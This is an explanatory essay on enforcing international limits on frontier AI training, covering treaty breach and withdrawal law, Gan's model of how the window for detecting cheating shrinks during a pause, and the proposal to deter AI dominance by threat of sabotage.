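Other parties usually begin by asking the suspected state for an explanation. Settling the matter can take a long time even when the evidence is good. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited one. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft. The two countries argued about it in the treaty's consultative commission and elsewhere until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach and his government agreed to dismantle the radar.

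If consultation fails, a treaty body can make a formal finding of noncompliance, as the IAEA's Board did with Iran. A finding makes it easier for governments to justify their response, because Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives them rights after a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the other state may suspend or end it. If it has more, any other party may suspend its own obligations when the breach radically changes every party's position. A secret training run above 10²⁷ FLOP might well be such a breach.

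Parties to the agreement can then impose sanctions, together or separately. Sanctions that bind every state need nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, and the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves or a friendly state. A party to a dispute must abstain when the council votes to recommend a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a way round the veto in the UN Security Council. If a party to the deal complained of significant non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and Russia and China couldn't stop it. An AI treaty could copy the procedure, but the council would have to approve it in advance, and neither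 the United States nor China is likely to let it apply to itself.

Negotiators could build the penalty into the technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions proposals under which the parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. The paper assumes, pessimistically, that no such system will exist. In that case, a great power's main reason to comply is that cheating would damage its reputation.

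### The response window in Gan's model

The United States and China can also respond to each other's cheating by resuming their own development. This deters cheating only if the other country finds out while it still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how that time can shrink during a pause.

In Gan's main example, two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, stop improving their models for 36 months but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes improving its models on the first day, it needs 12 months to match the leader's frozen models, because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up in less time, even though the gap between the two countries'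 models is the same.

Let w be the catch-up time in months and m the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret programme, in findings per month. The chance of catching the follower in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives a successful cheat a payoff of 3.2 and a state that keeps the agreement 2.5. A cheat that gets caught receives 1.0, the payoff from an open race, because the leader restarts. Cheating doesn't pay when

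3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, which means mw ≥ 0.383.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing but loses 27m to monitoring, where m is the intensity of monitoring, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

| Month in which the secret advance starts | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | Worth paying for a gain of 1.5? |
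|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement can hold until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it can hold until month 31.8, when so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't hold even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the agreement can hold only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

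These dates follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind them. He also assumes that a secret advance by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive, no matter when it began. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement can hold only until month 12.4.

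In the model, inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance to make cheating not worthwhile on average. Cheating would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a government that feared a single success would want a much higher chance of detection. Overtaking the frozen leader may also matter less than Gan assumes, because in the same example a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced level first. The follower gains only if it can exploit a temporary lead.

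The leader also has to be willing to restart, or its threat to do so isn't believable. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the underlying scenario, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would at first rather stay paused than race. The agreement can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous.

A treaty commitment to detect cheating within ten months is good enough on the first day of this example but too slow a year later. The dates are less useful than the general warning that inspections would have to get faster during the pause, or governments would have to limit new chips as well as training. Verified joint safety research also helps because it makes cooperation more valuable, and in the example it extends the agreement to month 25.5.

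### Terms for leaving

A member may want to leave because it no longer trusts the others, or because a country outside the agreement is catching up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* bases its proposed notice period on the second case, using the hypothetical example of an outside country that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so the paper recommends four months' notice, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead.

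The notice period is fairly short and would be at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. A shorter period gives the remaining members less time to persuade a state to stay. With 400,000 chips, a state that waited for its notice to expire could still finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP little more than six months after announcing its departure.

A notice period is more useful if the departing state must also explain why it is leaving. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to tell the other parties and the Security Council which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change and it radically transforms what the state still has to do. The paper suggests that a non-party's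 realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. A treaty that listed this event as grounds for withdrawal would avoid argument over whether it qualifies, although members could still dispute whether it had happened.

Exit terms can also stop a state from keeping some of what it gained as a member, though not the knowledge its engineers acquired. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve the right to take back material and equipment if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement. Chip exporters could write similar terms into their contracts, and cloud companies could end a departing state's access on the day it left.

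### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a response that doesn't depend on a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if a state seems close to dominating others through AI, its rivals will resort to sabotage. If every state knows this, it should deter them all from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

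A rival might begin by spying on a project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. To make the arrangement more stable, the proposal calls for states to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, and to build large data centres away from cities. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage would also have a reason to let others see what it was doing.

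International law is a serious obstacle to using force against such a state. The UN Charter forbids both the use and the threat of force, and allows self-defence only after an armed attack or, on a wider view that many states reject, when one is imminent. Training a model is neither an actual nor an imminent armed attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor because it expected Iraq to build nuclear weapons there. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

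Secretly corrupting another state's training run might not count as a use of force, but it could still violate that state's sovereignty. If that state had broken a treaty, a state injured by the breach might defend limited sabotage as a countermeasure. This defence would not cover sabotage against a state outside the treaty that had broken no rule. In either case, the Security Council could authorise action unless a permanent member vetoed it.

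A rival also has to recognise when to act. A nuclear test is a single event, but AI usually improves in small steps, none of which may seem worth an attack. The evidence could also be wrong. In the earlier invented example, even after a second test, a flagged building had only a 56 per cent chance of being an AI data centre. A mistaken finding would restart a race in Gan's model, but here it could lead to an attack on a warehouse in a nuclear-armed country.

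Supporters can fairly reply that very large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, and that deterrence doesn't require certain detection. But an attack on such a site might only delay the developer, who can keep copies of the saved weights elsewhere and resume training on other chips. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon had more running than before.

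The risk of escalation grows with each step. The targeted state might not know whether an attack on its power grid was meant to stop a training run or to begin a war, and it might strike first if it expected an attack on its data centres. Because inspectors' reports would help an attacker choose targets, the threat of sabotage also gives governments another reason to refuse inspections and build underground, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. Frightened governments might plausibly act as the proposal describes, but adopting it as policy would weaken the inspections that could show an attack to be unnecessary.

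### Is a partial agreement worth having?

The case against an agreement without one of the leading powers is that the holdout gains whatever the members give up. While the members hold back, it can hire their researchers, host their companies and use their published work.

Gan's simulations give this argument some support. When the follower races and only the leader adopts a ceiling on risk, the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the race, when its models are most powerful, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage.

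The same simulations also support a short pause by one country alone. If the leader pauses for 12 months while the follower continues, the risk falls to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent from a joint pause. This assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. Without that assumption, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79 per cent, because the follower later completes its own dangerous development. The percentages depend on the scenario's inputs, but the timing of a pause and the rival's later actions clearly matter.

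In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join and kept testing there, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still ended most atmospheric tests and made the remaining ones more embarrassing, and Australia and New Zealand took France to court. However, the three original parties gave up little, because they had already done hundreds of tests and could continue underground.

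The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its monitoring stations operate anyway. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea announced nuclear tests. The treaty may have helped to create a norm against testing, although states with large arsenals and good computer simulations also had less need to test.

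The value of an AI agreement that some states stay out of depends largely on what its members have to give up. A limit on training that bound only countries behind the frontier would restrict them without slowing the United States or China. If it bound only one of those two, the other could use the time to catch up or pull further ahead. But members benefit from reporting serious incidents, registering chips and sharing test results even if others stay out. A coalition that controlled important supplies could also slow a holdout, at least until the holdout developed its own sources.

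Negotiators can bring these duties into force in stages. Incident reports and chip registers could begin once a few states had ratified the treaty, and the ceiling on training could take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it. The ceiling might then be delayed for decades, like the 1996 nuclear test ban, which is still not in force, but the treaty wouldn't limit members' training while either country stayed out.
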